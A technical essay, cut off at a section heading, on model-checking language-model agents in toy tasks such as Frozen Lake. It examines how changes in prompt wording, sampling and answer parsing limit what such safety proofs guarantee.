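# Formal guarantees for language-model agents when the wording of states changes

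## How a language model acts on a described state

A language model can make the decisions in a control task. A program describes the current situation in text, the model replies in text, and the program reads an action from the reply and carries it out. Frozen Lake, a toy problem from reinforcement learning (training decision-making programs by trial and error), is small enough to show every part of this loop. An agent starts in one corner of a 4 by 4 grid of ice and has to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner without falling into any of four holes. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page documents the standard version, which represents the agent's position as a single number, row × 4 + column, with rows and columns numbered from zero.

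| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| row 1 | 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| row 3 | 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

When the agent stands between the two holes of row 1, the program stores its position as the number 6, but the language model receives the position as text. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), the prompt explains the grid, the holes and the moves, gives the current state as "pos=6", and asks for the name of an action. The paper also describes a tool that can prove statements about the resulting behaviour, such as an upper limit on the chance of ever falling into a hole. If someone rewrites "pos=6" as "row 1, column 2", the agent is still on the same cell, but whether the proof still holds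 depends on exactly what was proved. Explaining this requires a few definitions.

### The grid as a Markov decision process

A state assigns a value to every variable in the modelled environment. Frozen Lake has one variable, so "position = 6" is a complete state. Gross and colleagues also use a taxi task with many more variables, including the taxi's coordinates, its fuel and the passenger's location.

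A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set S of states, an initial state s₀, a set Act of actions, and a function Tr that gives, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution Tr(s, a) over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. Labels such as "water" mark the states that a safety requirement refers to.

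The actions on the ice are LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT and UP. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. A move off the edge leaves it where it is, and the episode ends when it reaches a hole or the frisbee. From cell 6, aiming for a hole can be safer than aiming for safe ice. If the model outputs UP, the agent lands in cell 2, hole 5 or hole 7 with equal probability, so it falls in two times out of three. If the model outputs LEFT, the agent heads for hole 5, but both slips land on safe ice (cells 2 and 10), so it falls in only one time out of three.

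A policy π: S → Act assigns an action to each state. It is memoryless if the action depends only on the current state, so the agent in cell 6 does the same thing whether it came from cell 2 or cell 10. For a language model, this means every decision starts from a fresh prompt with no record of earlier moves.

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the induced chain, in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states. A state is reachable if the chain has a positive probability of getting to it from the start. If the policy chooses UP in every state, an agent in cell 0 either hits an edge and stays there or slips right to cell 1. Elsewhere in the top row, it can only stay in place or slip sideways. The only reachable states are therefore cells 0 to 3, and the policy's action in cell 6 has no effect.

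A reachability probability is the chance that the chain ever enters a given set of states. Write h(s) for the probability of ever falling into a hole from state s. Then h is 1 in a hole and 0 at the frisbee, and in every other cell

h(s) = Σ Tr(s, π(s))(s′) · h(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The risk in a cell is the average of the risks in the possible next cells, weighted by the probability of moving to each. If these equations have several solutions, the risk is given by the smallest non-negative one. If the agent chooses UP in every cell, h(0) = 0. If it chooses LEFT in every cell, it slides up and down the left edge between cells 0, 4 and 8 until it slips into the hole at cell 12, so h(0) = 1.

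Model checking computes from a formal model whether, or with what probability, a stated property holds. Researchers usually write the properties of such chains in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The requirement "the probability of ever falling into a hole is at most 0.2" becomes P≤0.2(F water), where F stands for "eventually". LEFT everywhere violates this formula. UP everywhere satisfies it but never gets near the frisbee, which the formula doesn't require. PCTL can also express conditions that must hold until a goal is reached. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where U stands for "until". It requires that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal.

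### From state to text to action

A language model maps text to text, so it needs a translator on either side before it can be a policy. Gross and colleagues write the combination as

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The encoder I gives each state one rendering, the text that describes the state to the model. The encoder is usually a template with a slot for each value. The rendering is the whole prompt, including the task rules and other context, so adding a sentence about slipperiness changes the encoder, as does writing the position differently. The parts of the prompt also depend on each other. For example, the Frozen Lake prompt explains LEFT as "pos - 1" and DOWN as "pos + 4". If an engineer replaced only the last line with "row 1, column 2", the model would have to convert between two coordinate systems before it could use those rules.

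The function f is the language model. Gross and colleagues define it as a total mapping from strings to strings, which means it returns an output for every possible input. The action parser O then turns the output into an action. If O finds no valid action in the text, it returns a default action or raises an error.

The model checker examines the chain that the whole composition induces. With a second encoder I′ in place of I, the composition O(f(I′(s))) is formally another policy, and the rules of the grid don't guarantee that the two policies agree. In a made-up example, a model answers UP to every "pos=" prompt, and the coordinate wording changes its answer only in cell 1, to LEFT. From cell 1, LEFT moves the agent to cell 0, leaves it in place, or drops it into hole 5, each with probability 1/3. The agent can leave cells 0 and 1 only through the hole, so its probability of eventually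 falling in is 1, compared with 0 under the "pos=" wording.

Neither wording has a better claim to be the real one. In a later paper, Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, sketch a prompt for a 5 by 5 grid that gives the position as a pair, (1,3). There the model's job is to judge actions for an explanation, and it does not steer the agent, but the template plays the same part. (Whether two texts do describe the same state is a question of its own. "Row 1" is the second row only for a reader who counts from zero.)

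An ordinary numeric controller doesn't have this problem, at least in this form. The policy network that Gross describes takes a vector of d integers, one for each state variable, and returns a number for each action. The controller then takes the action with the largest number. For Frozen Lake, d is 1. The size of the first weight matrix fixes the input format, so the network can take 6 as input but not "pos=6" or the pair (1, 2). A designer who prefers pairs has to build and verify another network.

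The interface of a larger controller gives each input one meaning. If a programmer swaps the x and y inputs, the network still computes an action, but the swap is a bug because the new vector correctly describes some other state. A sensor that reports 5 in place of 6 also describes the state wrongly. With text, however, many inputs correctly describe the same state, and f returns an answer for each.

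### Wording, sampling and parsing

The action in cell 6 can vary even when the wording stays the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software draws each token from a probability distribution that the model computes. The model therefore assigns each prompt a distribution over outputs, which is how Gross defines it in the 2026 paper. Gross and colleagues made f deterministic by fixing the seed of the random number generator.

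The usual alternative is to set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. In the experiment behind Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of an identical prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. With arithmetic routines that ignore the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and still found that reusing stored computation from earlier prompts could change the output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) matches each cause to its remedy, seeds for the sampling and batch-invariant serving for the numerical differences. Engineers can remove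 this randomness if they accept slower processing, but the output remains sensitive to wording.

Changing the wording also often affects a model's answers more than sampling the same wording again. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from three test sets, with seven equivalent wordings per question and five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within the same wording. These percentages come from single questions with right and wrong answers, so they don't transfer to steering an agent across ice, but the same method can be used there by holding the wording fixed to measure the noise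 and then varying it. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly divides the variance in correctness among item difficulty, the prompt and the run, and treats the prompt's share as an upper bound on the effect of wording alone.

The parser that extracts the answer from a model's text is easier to overlook. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, saved a small model's answers to 512 school mathematics problems and ran two parsers on the same saved texts. Accuracy was 77.3% with a strict parser that required an exact final-line format and 85.7% with one that accepted more variants. On a separate set of 64 problems, they instead added an instruction about the answer format to the prompt, and a quarter of the answers changed. In an earlier run they had changed the parser and the prompt together and could not tell how much each had contributed.

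Game-playing agents have the same issue. In one set of 5,000 decisions in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), the parser had to repair 24 malformed replies. In another set of 1,000, one incomplete reply led to a random move. The paper therefore treats the score as a result of the whole deployed system, not just of the model's correctly parsed choices. Likewise, a verified property of O(f(I(s))) is a property of the whole system. If a model on the frozen lake never produced a readable answer, the system would always take the default action, and the probability of reaching a hole would be 0 if that default were UP and 1 if it were LEFT.

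The question about "pos=6" and "row 1, column 2" is best asked with sampling and parsing held fixed (f deterministic and O the same throughout) while the rendering changes. The parser still matters, because a new wording may lead the model to output a different move or to phrase the same move in a way the parser doesn't recognize. In either case, the agent acts differently.

### Who chooses the text

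In the simplest deployment, the deployer's own code fills in the same template as in the proof. The deployed encoder is then the one in the proof, so the question of other wordings doesn't arise until somebody edits the code.

People do edit the code, and testing may not catch the effect. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter messages to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) of its programming agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. In a later, broader set of evaluations, two models did 3% worse on one evaluation with the instruction, and the company withdrew it four days after release. Although the instruction didn't describe a state, it was part of the prompt and therefore part of I.

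Users may describe the state themselves, without a template. For the same state, one person might write that the agent is between the two holes in the second row, and another might type "6".

Tools are another source of variation in wording. A tool here is a program that the model calls for information, and its developer decides what the returned text looks like. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) notes that agents may have access to hundreds of tools, some written by other developers. It also reports that the choice between XML, JSON and Markdown for a tool's reply can affect performance, and that no format is best for every task and model. The deployer may not learn of a change. Datalayer's *Results*, a documentation page for a server through which agents work with Jupyter notebooks, describes a tool that returned its list as a tab-separated table. When the columns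 moved, the agent read a different column and continued without an error.

Some tools let the agent choose the format of the text they return. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that looks up a conversation on the messaging service Slack can request a "detailed" reply of 206 tokens or a "concise" one of 72 that leaves out the identifiers, so the model's earlier output affects which text it receives next. The text may also come from another agent that looks at the grid and describes its state in its own words. Because the encoder is then a language model that samples its output, it may describe cell 6 differently each time the agent returns there.

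## What model checking proves about a language-model policy

Gross and colleagues' tool handles the simplest of these deployments, in which one program fills in one template at every step. The tool needs an MDP, a language model, an encoder, an action parser and a PCTL formula. The user writes the MDP in PRISM, a modelling language in which each command gives an action, when it is available, and the probabilities of its outcomes. The tool queries the language model one state at a time to determine its behaviour, which the PRISM file does not describe.

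### Building the chain

Take a model that answers UP to every Frozen Lake prompt. The tool builds the induced chain as follows.

1. It starts in cell 0. The encoder writes the number 0 into the template, and the tool sends the whole prompt to the model.
2. The model returns the text "UP", and the parser turns this text into an action.
3. The tool looks up this action in the MDP. From cell 0, UP leaves the agent in place with probability 2/3 and lets it slip to cell 1 with probability 1/3. The tool adds these two transitions to the chain and ignores the outcomes of the other three actions.
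4. Cell 1 is new, so the tool repeats the same steps there, and then in cells 2 and 3.
5. When every state in the chain has an action, the tool passes the chain and the formula to a model checker called Storm.

The finished chain has 4 states and 10 transitions. The tool never asks the model about cell 4, because no transition leads there.

This procedure comes from COOL-MC, an older tool for verifying policies trained with reinforcement learning. Gross and colleagues added the translation between numbers and text, and a connection to Ollama, which runs open models locally. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the procedure to a 717-state model of hospital treatment. The full MDP has 112,821 transitions, while the chain of one trained policy has 35,045.

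*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as a decade-old model checker that fits into many workflows through Python. To find the probability that the agent ever falls into a hole, for example, Storm solves the equations for h from the previous section. Gross notes that the answer covers the whole chain, unlike an estimate from simulated runs, but has a small numerical error. A result of 0 doesn't depend on the arithmetic, because the agent can't fall into a hole if the finished chain contains none.

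### Fixed seeds and fallback actions

The tool queries each state once and reuses the answer, which is valid only if the model would give the same answer on every later visit. Suppose the model's sampled reply in cell 1 is UP nine times out of ten and LEFT otherwise. A single query will probably return UP, and Storm will then report a risk of 0. In deployment, the agent moves along the top row and keeps returning to cell 1. Eventually the model outputs LEFT there and the agent slips into hole 5, so the true risk is 1.

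Gross and colleagues prevent this by setting the seed to 42 for every model. The alternative is to put the randomness into the chain. If p(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ p(a | s) · Tr(s, a)(s′), summed over the available actions.

Ollama didn't give Gross and colleagues access to the token probabilities that this would require.

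A seed doesn't remove the rounding differences described earlier, and these can also arise when the agent moves to another machine. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists different graphics processors, driver versions and library updates among the things that can change the numerical results. The verified policy therefore includes the machine it ran on, at least until someone checks that another machine produces the same answers. (For a task with 17 prompts, this check is easy.)

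The parser has a default action, so some action follows whatever the model writes. In the Taxi task, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, produced two faulty actions in a chain of six states. Up to a third of the policy that Storm checked may therefore have come from the default. If a reply names a real action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. Gross explains this rule for policy networks whose weights a language model writes.

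*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a more cautious scheme for another language-model agent. After an unreadable reply, the system queries the model once more at temperature zero. If that fails too, it takes a default action chosen for the task. In the Tiger problem, where the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, the default is to listen for another clue. The system logs how often it falls back, and Gross and colleagues similarly count faulty actions.

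### What the experiments found

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome in each task and, in brackets, the number of states in the chain. The baseline is a policy they trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into a hole | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 (17) | 0 (6) | no result within 5 hours |
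| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 (17) | 1 (11) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 (17) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 (17) | 0 (11) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (4) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Trained baseline | 0.18 (14) | 0 (252) | 0 (130) |

These models are long outdated, and the method matters more than the scores. In newer tests by Gross and Spieker, which focused on difficult states, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 31B each named a best move in 55% of the Frozen Lake questions, compared with 27% for random guessing. Those tests graded single answers and didn't build a chain from them.

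In the Frozen Lake column, four of the five models did hardly better than an agent that picks every direction at random, which falls into a hole with probability 0.986. Mistral's agent has probability 0 of falling in because it never leaves the top row. Its chain has 4 states, and only a policy that chooses UP in every cell of that row gives a 4-state chain with no risk. The agent slides back and forth there forever and never gets the frisbee, although the prompt asks the model to maximize the chance of reaching it.

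The baseline's 0.18 is as low as the risk can go for a policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the frisbee. One such policy chooses LEFT in cells 0, 4, 6 and 10, UP in cells 1, 2, 3 and 8, DOWN in cells 9 and 14, and RIGHT in cell 13. Its only dangerous cell is cell 6, between the two holes. Solving the equations gives

h(6) = 8/17, h(10) = 4/17, h(13) = 2/17, h(14) = 1/17,

and 3/17 in each of the other cells where the agent still has to move. The risk from the start is therefore 3/17, or about 0.18. This policy's chain has 14 states and 34 transitions, which are exactly the numbers that Gross and colleagues report for the baseline.

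A formula that requires the agent to reach the frisbee without first entering a hole would have shown Mistral's failure. The probability of satisfying it, P(¬water U frisbee), is 14/17 for the baseline and 0 for Mistral. The tool can check such formulas, but Gross and colleagues used only simple reachability because the language models performed so poorly.

In Taxi, every result is 0 or 1. Each language model's chain has as many transitions as states, so every state has exactly one successor and nothing is random. The taxi either runs out of fuel or loops forever without running out. The baseline's chain has 507 transitions for 252 states, so the task contains random events, but none of the language models' taxis reached one.

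The chains can grow quickly in Stock Market. Llama 3.2 reached 691 states and went bankrupt with probability 0.15. Gemma 3n and Mistral each produced a chain with 48 states and 140 transitions. These counts are consistent with a policy that always answers HOLD, so that only the prices change, but they are not enough to confirm it.

The language model takes up nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 Frozen Lake states, or about 15 minutes per state. Mistral needed half a second for its four states.

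### How many texts the proof examines

The tool sends one string to the model for each reachable state. In Frozen Lake it sends at most 17, one for each cell and one for an extra state that marks the end of the episode. The game is already over in six of these states (the four holes, the frisbee and the end state), so at most 11 answers affect the result, and Mistral's result depends on four of them.

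The tool also doesn't examine the network's internals. Gross and colleagues count this as an advantage, since most methods for verifying neural networks depend on the network's architecture and size, and theirs works with any model that answers prompts. But it also means that the tool has no information about the model beyond the answers it receives. If Mistral were replaced with a four-line table that returns "UP" for the prompts with pos=0, pos=1, pos=2 and pos=3, the chain and the proof would be the same. Two functions that agree on these four prompts can still differ on every other prompt, including "row 1, column 2".

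In Taxi, there can be fewer distinct texts than states. The state includes the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and destination, whether the passenger is on board, and the number of completed jobs. The prompt includes only the two coordinates and the fuel level. A taxi at (3, 2) with 4 units of fuel produces the same text whether it is empty or carrying a passenger, so the model has to choose the same action in both cases. The prompt never mentions passengers, and it lists the four directions but not picking up or dropping off.

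The proof remains valid because the model checker still tracks the full state and applies the chosen action to each state separately. COOL-MC handles this situation in general with an observation function 𝕆: S → O, which maps each state to the policy's input. In the hospital model, PRISM stores a patient's condition as a single integer, and 𝕆 converts it into 47 clinical measurements. The policy then chooses the action π(𝕆(s)), and the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, π(𝕆(s)))(s′).

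An encoder is an observation function whose observations are texts. It can map several states to the same text, as the Taxi encoder does, but it maps each state to only one text, so the definition doesn't allow paraphrases of the same state.

COOL-MC can, however, swap one observation function for another and start again. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, uses this to study a policy for maintaining three bridges. A technique called feature lumping replaces the exact values of one variable with coarser ones, rebuilds the chain and recomputes the probability. If the probability hardly changes, the policy doesn't need the exact values. A new wording for a language model would call for the same treatment, with a new chain built from new answers. (The comparison isn't perfect, since lumping removes information and a good paraphrase keeps it.)

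### The certificate

A successful verification yields a conditional statement. For Mistral on Frozen Lake, the conditions are these:

- The language model f has the same weights as in the experiment and runs with seed 42, on hardware and software that reproduce its outputs.
- The encoder I puts the number of the current cell into the same template at every step and adds nothing else, such as a record of earlier moves.
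- The parser O reads the output by the same rules and has the same default action.
- The environment behaves like the MDP. The agent starts in cell 0, slips with the stated probabilities, and the program always knows which cell the agent is in.

If all of this holds, the probability that the agent ever falls into a hole is 0.

The ban on earlier moves in the prompt is easy to break by accident, because chat software often carries earlier messages over from one request to the next. *Belief-State Engine* guards against this by rebuilding the prompt at every step and resetting any interface that stores hidden history.

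The condition that the MDP matches the environment is trivially true for Frozen Lake, since the MDP is the game. In other settings, this condition can be the weakest part of the guarantee. For example, the transition probabilities in the hospital model come from about 17,000 patient records collected between 2001 and 2012. Storm computes a survival probability of 0.8751 for the trained policy in this model, but Gross warns that changes in clinical standards since the records were collected may limit the relevance of such policies.

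Someone also has to write the MDP and the formula correctly, and giving this job to a language model is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

### The encoder as part of the system

Four strings are very little evidence about Mistral 7B as a model. If a user types "I'm in the top left corner, where should I go?", the certificate does not apply, even though the agent is in cell 0.

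Gross and colleagues can fairly reply that they claim compliance only for the model's policy "in combination with the input encoder and action parser function". On this view the encoder is part of the system, like the weights, and nobody expects a proof about one system to cover another. The reply is adequate if the deployed program contains the same encoder and parser, because the model then never receives a text that the tool hasn't checked.

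The reply still holds if the deployer occasionally edits the template. Each edit creates a new system, and the deployer can run the tool again before releasing it. This takes half a second for Mistral on Frozen Lake, but for a slow reasoning model on a task with thousands of states, it may take too long to repeat after every small correction to the prompt.

The proof needs a fixed function I, and there is none when the text comes from users, from tools that other people maintain, or from another language model. The certificate remains true, but it does not describe the system in use.

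The results also don't support a ranking of models. Gross and colleagues present their method as a way to compare language models exactly, and the numbers are exact, but each comparison uses a single template per task. They report that the models did worse than the baseline "under the current state encoder" and that they did not try to optimize the prompts. In their later work on explanations, Gross and Spieker concede that rewording the same environment can shift the scores. Mistral's 0 and Llama's 0.97 could be quite different if the template used coordinates instead of "pos=".

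### Verifying more than one prompt

One could run the tool once for each template. No published work appears to have done this for a policy, but Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did something similar for generated text in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, a month before they presented the policy tool. Their program, LLMChecker, builds a chain in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token. It uses the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't need a seed. To keep the chain small, it follows only the most probable tokens at each step and collects the rest in a single end state.

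One experiment with LLMChecker started from "The player won because" and replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock". For each version, LLMChecker computed the probability that the next three tokens would lean towards male terms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities than "contestant" and "jock". Each start string has its own chain, so the results for these words prove nothing about an untested synonym.

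Verifying a policy separately under each wording also doesn't guarantee that it is safe when the wording changes between steps. Suppose a taxi is on a road with a gas station at each end. With one wording, the model always drives north and reaches the northern station in time. With another, it always drives south and reaches the southern one. Both policies pass verification, but if the wording alternates at each step, the taxi moves back and forth between two cells until the tank is empty. A proof that covers this case has to follow both answers in every state, which sound abstraction can do.

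## When two texts describe the same state

We must choose which texts describe a state before a proof can track several answers in that state. The rendering relation R records this choice as a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state and t is a text. We call t a rendering of s if (s, t) is in R. An encoder I picks one rendering I(s) for each state s, so (s, I(s)) is in R for every s.

Suppose R contains two prompts for every cell of Frozen Lake, one like "pos=6" and one like "row 1, column 2". The agent has to move in 11 cells, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 encoders that pick one prompt per cell. Only two of them use the same template throughout, and the rest mix templates, for example with numbers in the top row and coordinates elsewhere. A mixed encoder can also make the taxi move back and forth until its tank is empty, because the fuel level is part of the state and every step therefore leads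 to a new state, which may be worded differently.

The texts in R have to be whole prompts, because the same line can describe different states depending on the rest of the prompt. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) had GPT-4o play three simple games through text, and "State: 6" is a possible input in two of them. In the lake game, it means the cell between the two holes. Their version of Taxi combines four values into one number, ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination, so 6 means that the taxi is in the top left corner, the passenger is at the green stop and the destination is the yellow one.

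### Four kinds of change

Reformatting changes the separators, tags or order of a text's parts, but not the content. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which the agent tidies a house. One prompt lists the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines. Another has the same parts in a different order, and a third puts tags around each part. The observation (an empty fridge, a bottle of cold water in the cupboard, a clean mug on the table) is the same in all three.

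Re-expression changes the wording of a state's values. In *PARL*, a script turns "State: 6" into a sentence that puts the player at row 1, column 2 of a 4 by 4 grid. This is riskier in blackjack, where the example sentence for the cards 10, 6 and 4 gives only their total, 20. The game's state also includes whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. If the script used the same sentence for an ace and a 9, two states would share one text. At 20 the player should stop in both states, but at 18 against a dealer's 9, the player should draw with an ace that can count as 11 and stop without one.

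A paraphrase of the state description changes its words and grammar. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure, and shows how much sameness of meaning depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are nearly equivalent when they are about one pet, but somebody who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. Programs that write paraphrases can also lose the meaning entirely. In an example from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a user tells a chatbot that they like chatting to a human and asks whether it is one, and the language model Vicuna rephrases this as asking whether the chatbot enjoys conversation.

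The instructions around the state description can change too. Aissi and colleagues' fourth prompt runs all the parts together as prose. It also includes advice that the other three prompts lack, to look for things that are out of place and put them away, so it differs from them in content as well as wording.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, keep information and style apart. Their agents repeatedly choose routes through a road network. The prompt reports either everyone's past choices or only the agent's own, either earnings or regret (how much more the best choice would have earned), and either the full chat or a summary. Agents with less information about the others switched routes less often. True information can therefore change behaviour, and an experiment that changes the information and the wording together can't attribute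 the effect to either. (Even here the separation isn't perfect, because a summary leaves out details.)

### Lost, added and ambiguous information

A rendering is lossless if it determines the state, lossy if it is true of several states, and ambiguous if readers can understand it in more than one way. "Row 1, column 2" is ambiguous because it means cell 6 if rows and columns are counted from 0, and cell 1 if they are counted from 1. The *PARL* prompt for Frozen Lake prevents this by stating that rows and columns start at 0.

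Replacing "fuel=2" with "fuel is low" loses information, because the new text is also true of a taxi with 1 unit of fuel. Gross and colleagues include a similar prompt in their introduction, where the fuel level is "below 10%" and the taxi can go to the gas station or drive on. That prompt gives neither the exact fuel level nor the taxi's position, so it fits many states.

Changing the units can preserve the exact state or lose information. If the fuel tank holds 30 units, "2 of 30" gives the exact level, while rounding to the nearest ten percent gives 10% for both 2 and 3 units. A bare "fuel=20" is ambiguous, since it could mean units or percent.

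The *PARL* prompt for Frozen Lake leaves out a different kind of information, the locations of the holes, which Gross and colleagues' prompt lists. The state is still complete, because the position is the only variable and the holes never move, but the prompt lacks information about the task. GPT-4o could get some of this information from the record of earlier episodes that *PARL* adds to the prompt. It reached the frisbee in about two thirds of the test episodes with a record of 100 episodes, and in none without a record.

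Adding advice to a prompt can solve part of the task for the model without changing the state. For example, the prompt for cell 6 might include the true statement that no move is safer than LEFT.

Finally, "there is a hole directly to the agent's left" is clear but lossy, because it is true in two cells, 6 and 13.

### Three criteria for the same state

A designer could admit a text if a fixed program D can recover the state from it. D takes any text and returns either a state or a rejection, and (s, t) is in R exactly when D(t) = s. For Frozen Lake, D might accept a prompt with "pos=" and a number, or one with a row and a column, and convert the row and column to a position number with row × 4 + column.

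Alternatively, the designer could ask competent readers which state a text describes and admit the text if they agree. This is closer to what people mean by a paraphrase, but readers can check only a limited number of texts, and they make mistakes. An illustration in Aissi and colleagues' appendix is supposed to show one state of a grid game in four formulations. In the first two, the agent has to find a purple box and there is a wall two steps ahead, but in the other two the box is grey and the wall is three steps ahead. The mistake is probably in the illustration and not in the experiments, but a program like D would have caught it.

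Aissi and colleagues themselves assume something else, which they call preserving information. Let π* be an optimal policy that acts on the original observations and πᵢ* an optimal policy that acts on prompts in formulation i. For every goal g and every formulation i, they assume that

E[R_g(τ)] under πᵢ* = E[R_g(τ)] under π*,

where τ is a run of the game and R_g(τ) is its total discounted reward. In other words, a perfect player would do equally well with any of the prompts.

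The three criteria disagree on some of the hard cases:

| Change | Does D recover the state? | Do readers agree on the state? | Is the best possible reward the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates for "pos=6", counting from zero explained | yes | yes | yes |
| "Fuel is low" for "fuel=2" | no | no | depends on the task |
| Holes left out | yes | yes | yes |
| True advice added | yes | yes | yes |
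| "Hole directly to the left" for cells 6 and 13 | no | no | yes |
| The texts for cells 1 and 9 swapped | no, it returns the wrong cell | yes, on the wrong cell | yes |

The reward criterion is the most permissive because an optimal policy can be any function from texts to actions. One such function returns LEFT for "pos=6" whether or not the prompt mentions the holes. Another returns RIGHT for "hole directly to the left", which is a best move in both cells (in cell 6, LEFT and RIGHT are equally good). If the encoder always writes "pos=9" for cell 1 and "pos=1" for cell 9, a third function undoes the swap, even though both texts are false.

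A lossy text fails the reward criterion only when the states it merges need different actions. "The agent is next to a hole" is true in eight of the 11 cells, including cell 1, where only UP is best, and cell 9, where only DOWN is best. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states by their optimal action, which gives the smallest model that still contains an optimal policy. For Frozen Lake, four texts would be enough, one for each action.

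### A good policy exists, but the model may not follow it

Equal best rewards do not determine how a particular language model acts. When coordinates replace "pos=", the made-up model from earlier changes only its answer in cell 1, and the risk of falling into a hole rises from 0 to 1, although both wordings pass all three criteria. A guarantee requires either invariance, meaning O(f(t)) = O(f(t′)) for all renderings t and t′ of the same state, or a proof that the differences do no harm. But invariance does not show that the texts are useful, because a model that always answers UP is invariant even with useless texts.

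*PARL* offers a real example. The script's sentence and the bare number give the same position, so the same rewards are possible with both. During training on Frozen Lake, GPT-4o's average reward reached 1 after 32 episodes with the sentences, but with the numbers it was only 0.55 when training ended. Each average covers five episodes, and an average of 1 takes some luck because no policy reaches the frisbee with probability above 14/17. Aissi and colleagues also found that models trained on one formulation often did worse on the others, although they had assumed that an optimal policy would not do worse.

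According to *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024), even a conventional planner may not recover the optimal policy when states with the same optimal action are merged.

The reward criterion is also weak for safety work because a reward may not measure the risk in question. The reward that Gross and colleagues list for Taxi depends on passengers and distances but not on fuel. Two prompts could therefore allow the same reward and lead to different risks of running out of fuel.

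### Why swapping words is not enough

Much of the older work on robustness in language processing avoids the question of meaning by considering only small changes to embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words. A classifier f is robust in this sense at a text x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose vectors lie within a small distance ε of those of x. A weaker version requires this only when the vectors of x′ belong to real words, so it covers replacing words with others whose vectors are nearby.

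La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this covers too little. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" also handles "the film was nice", but it may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They also point out that the neighbours can include words with the wrong meaning, since embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together. The same problems arise on the lake. Changing one character of "pos=6" gives "pos=7", which is a hole, while "row 1, column 2" describes the same cell as "pos=6" but shares almost no text with it.

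Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule that turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts. An idealized judge, the Oracle, has to accept each of them as a valid input for the task. If the model's performance on the task is p and its performance on a new text is p′, the model is τ-semantically robust for that rule and text when

E[p′] ≥ p − τ, averaged over S′.

A rule for rewriting text may change the right answer. One such rule negates a sentence, so "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", and a robust model has to change its answer. In experiments with small networks, training for robustness within a distance ε gave mixed results on such rules. It raised one type of network's accuracy on negated sentences from 38% to between 47% and 50%, but lowered another type's accuracy on sentences with mixed sentiment from 47% to below 30%.

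La Malfa and Kwiatkowska are right about what the older definition leaves out, but their own definition is not yet enough for a safety proof. It relies on an average, which can hide a fatal exception, as with the single changed answer in cell 1. It also relies on the Oracle, which is always right by definition but which nobody can run. In their experiments, they replaced the Oracle with sentence templates whose correct labels they knew in advance, which is close to what a proof requires.

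### A rule that a program can apply

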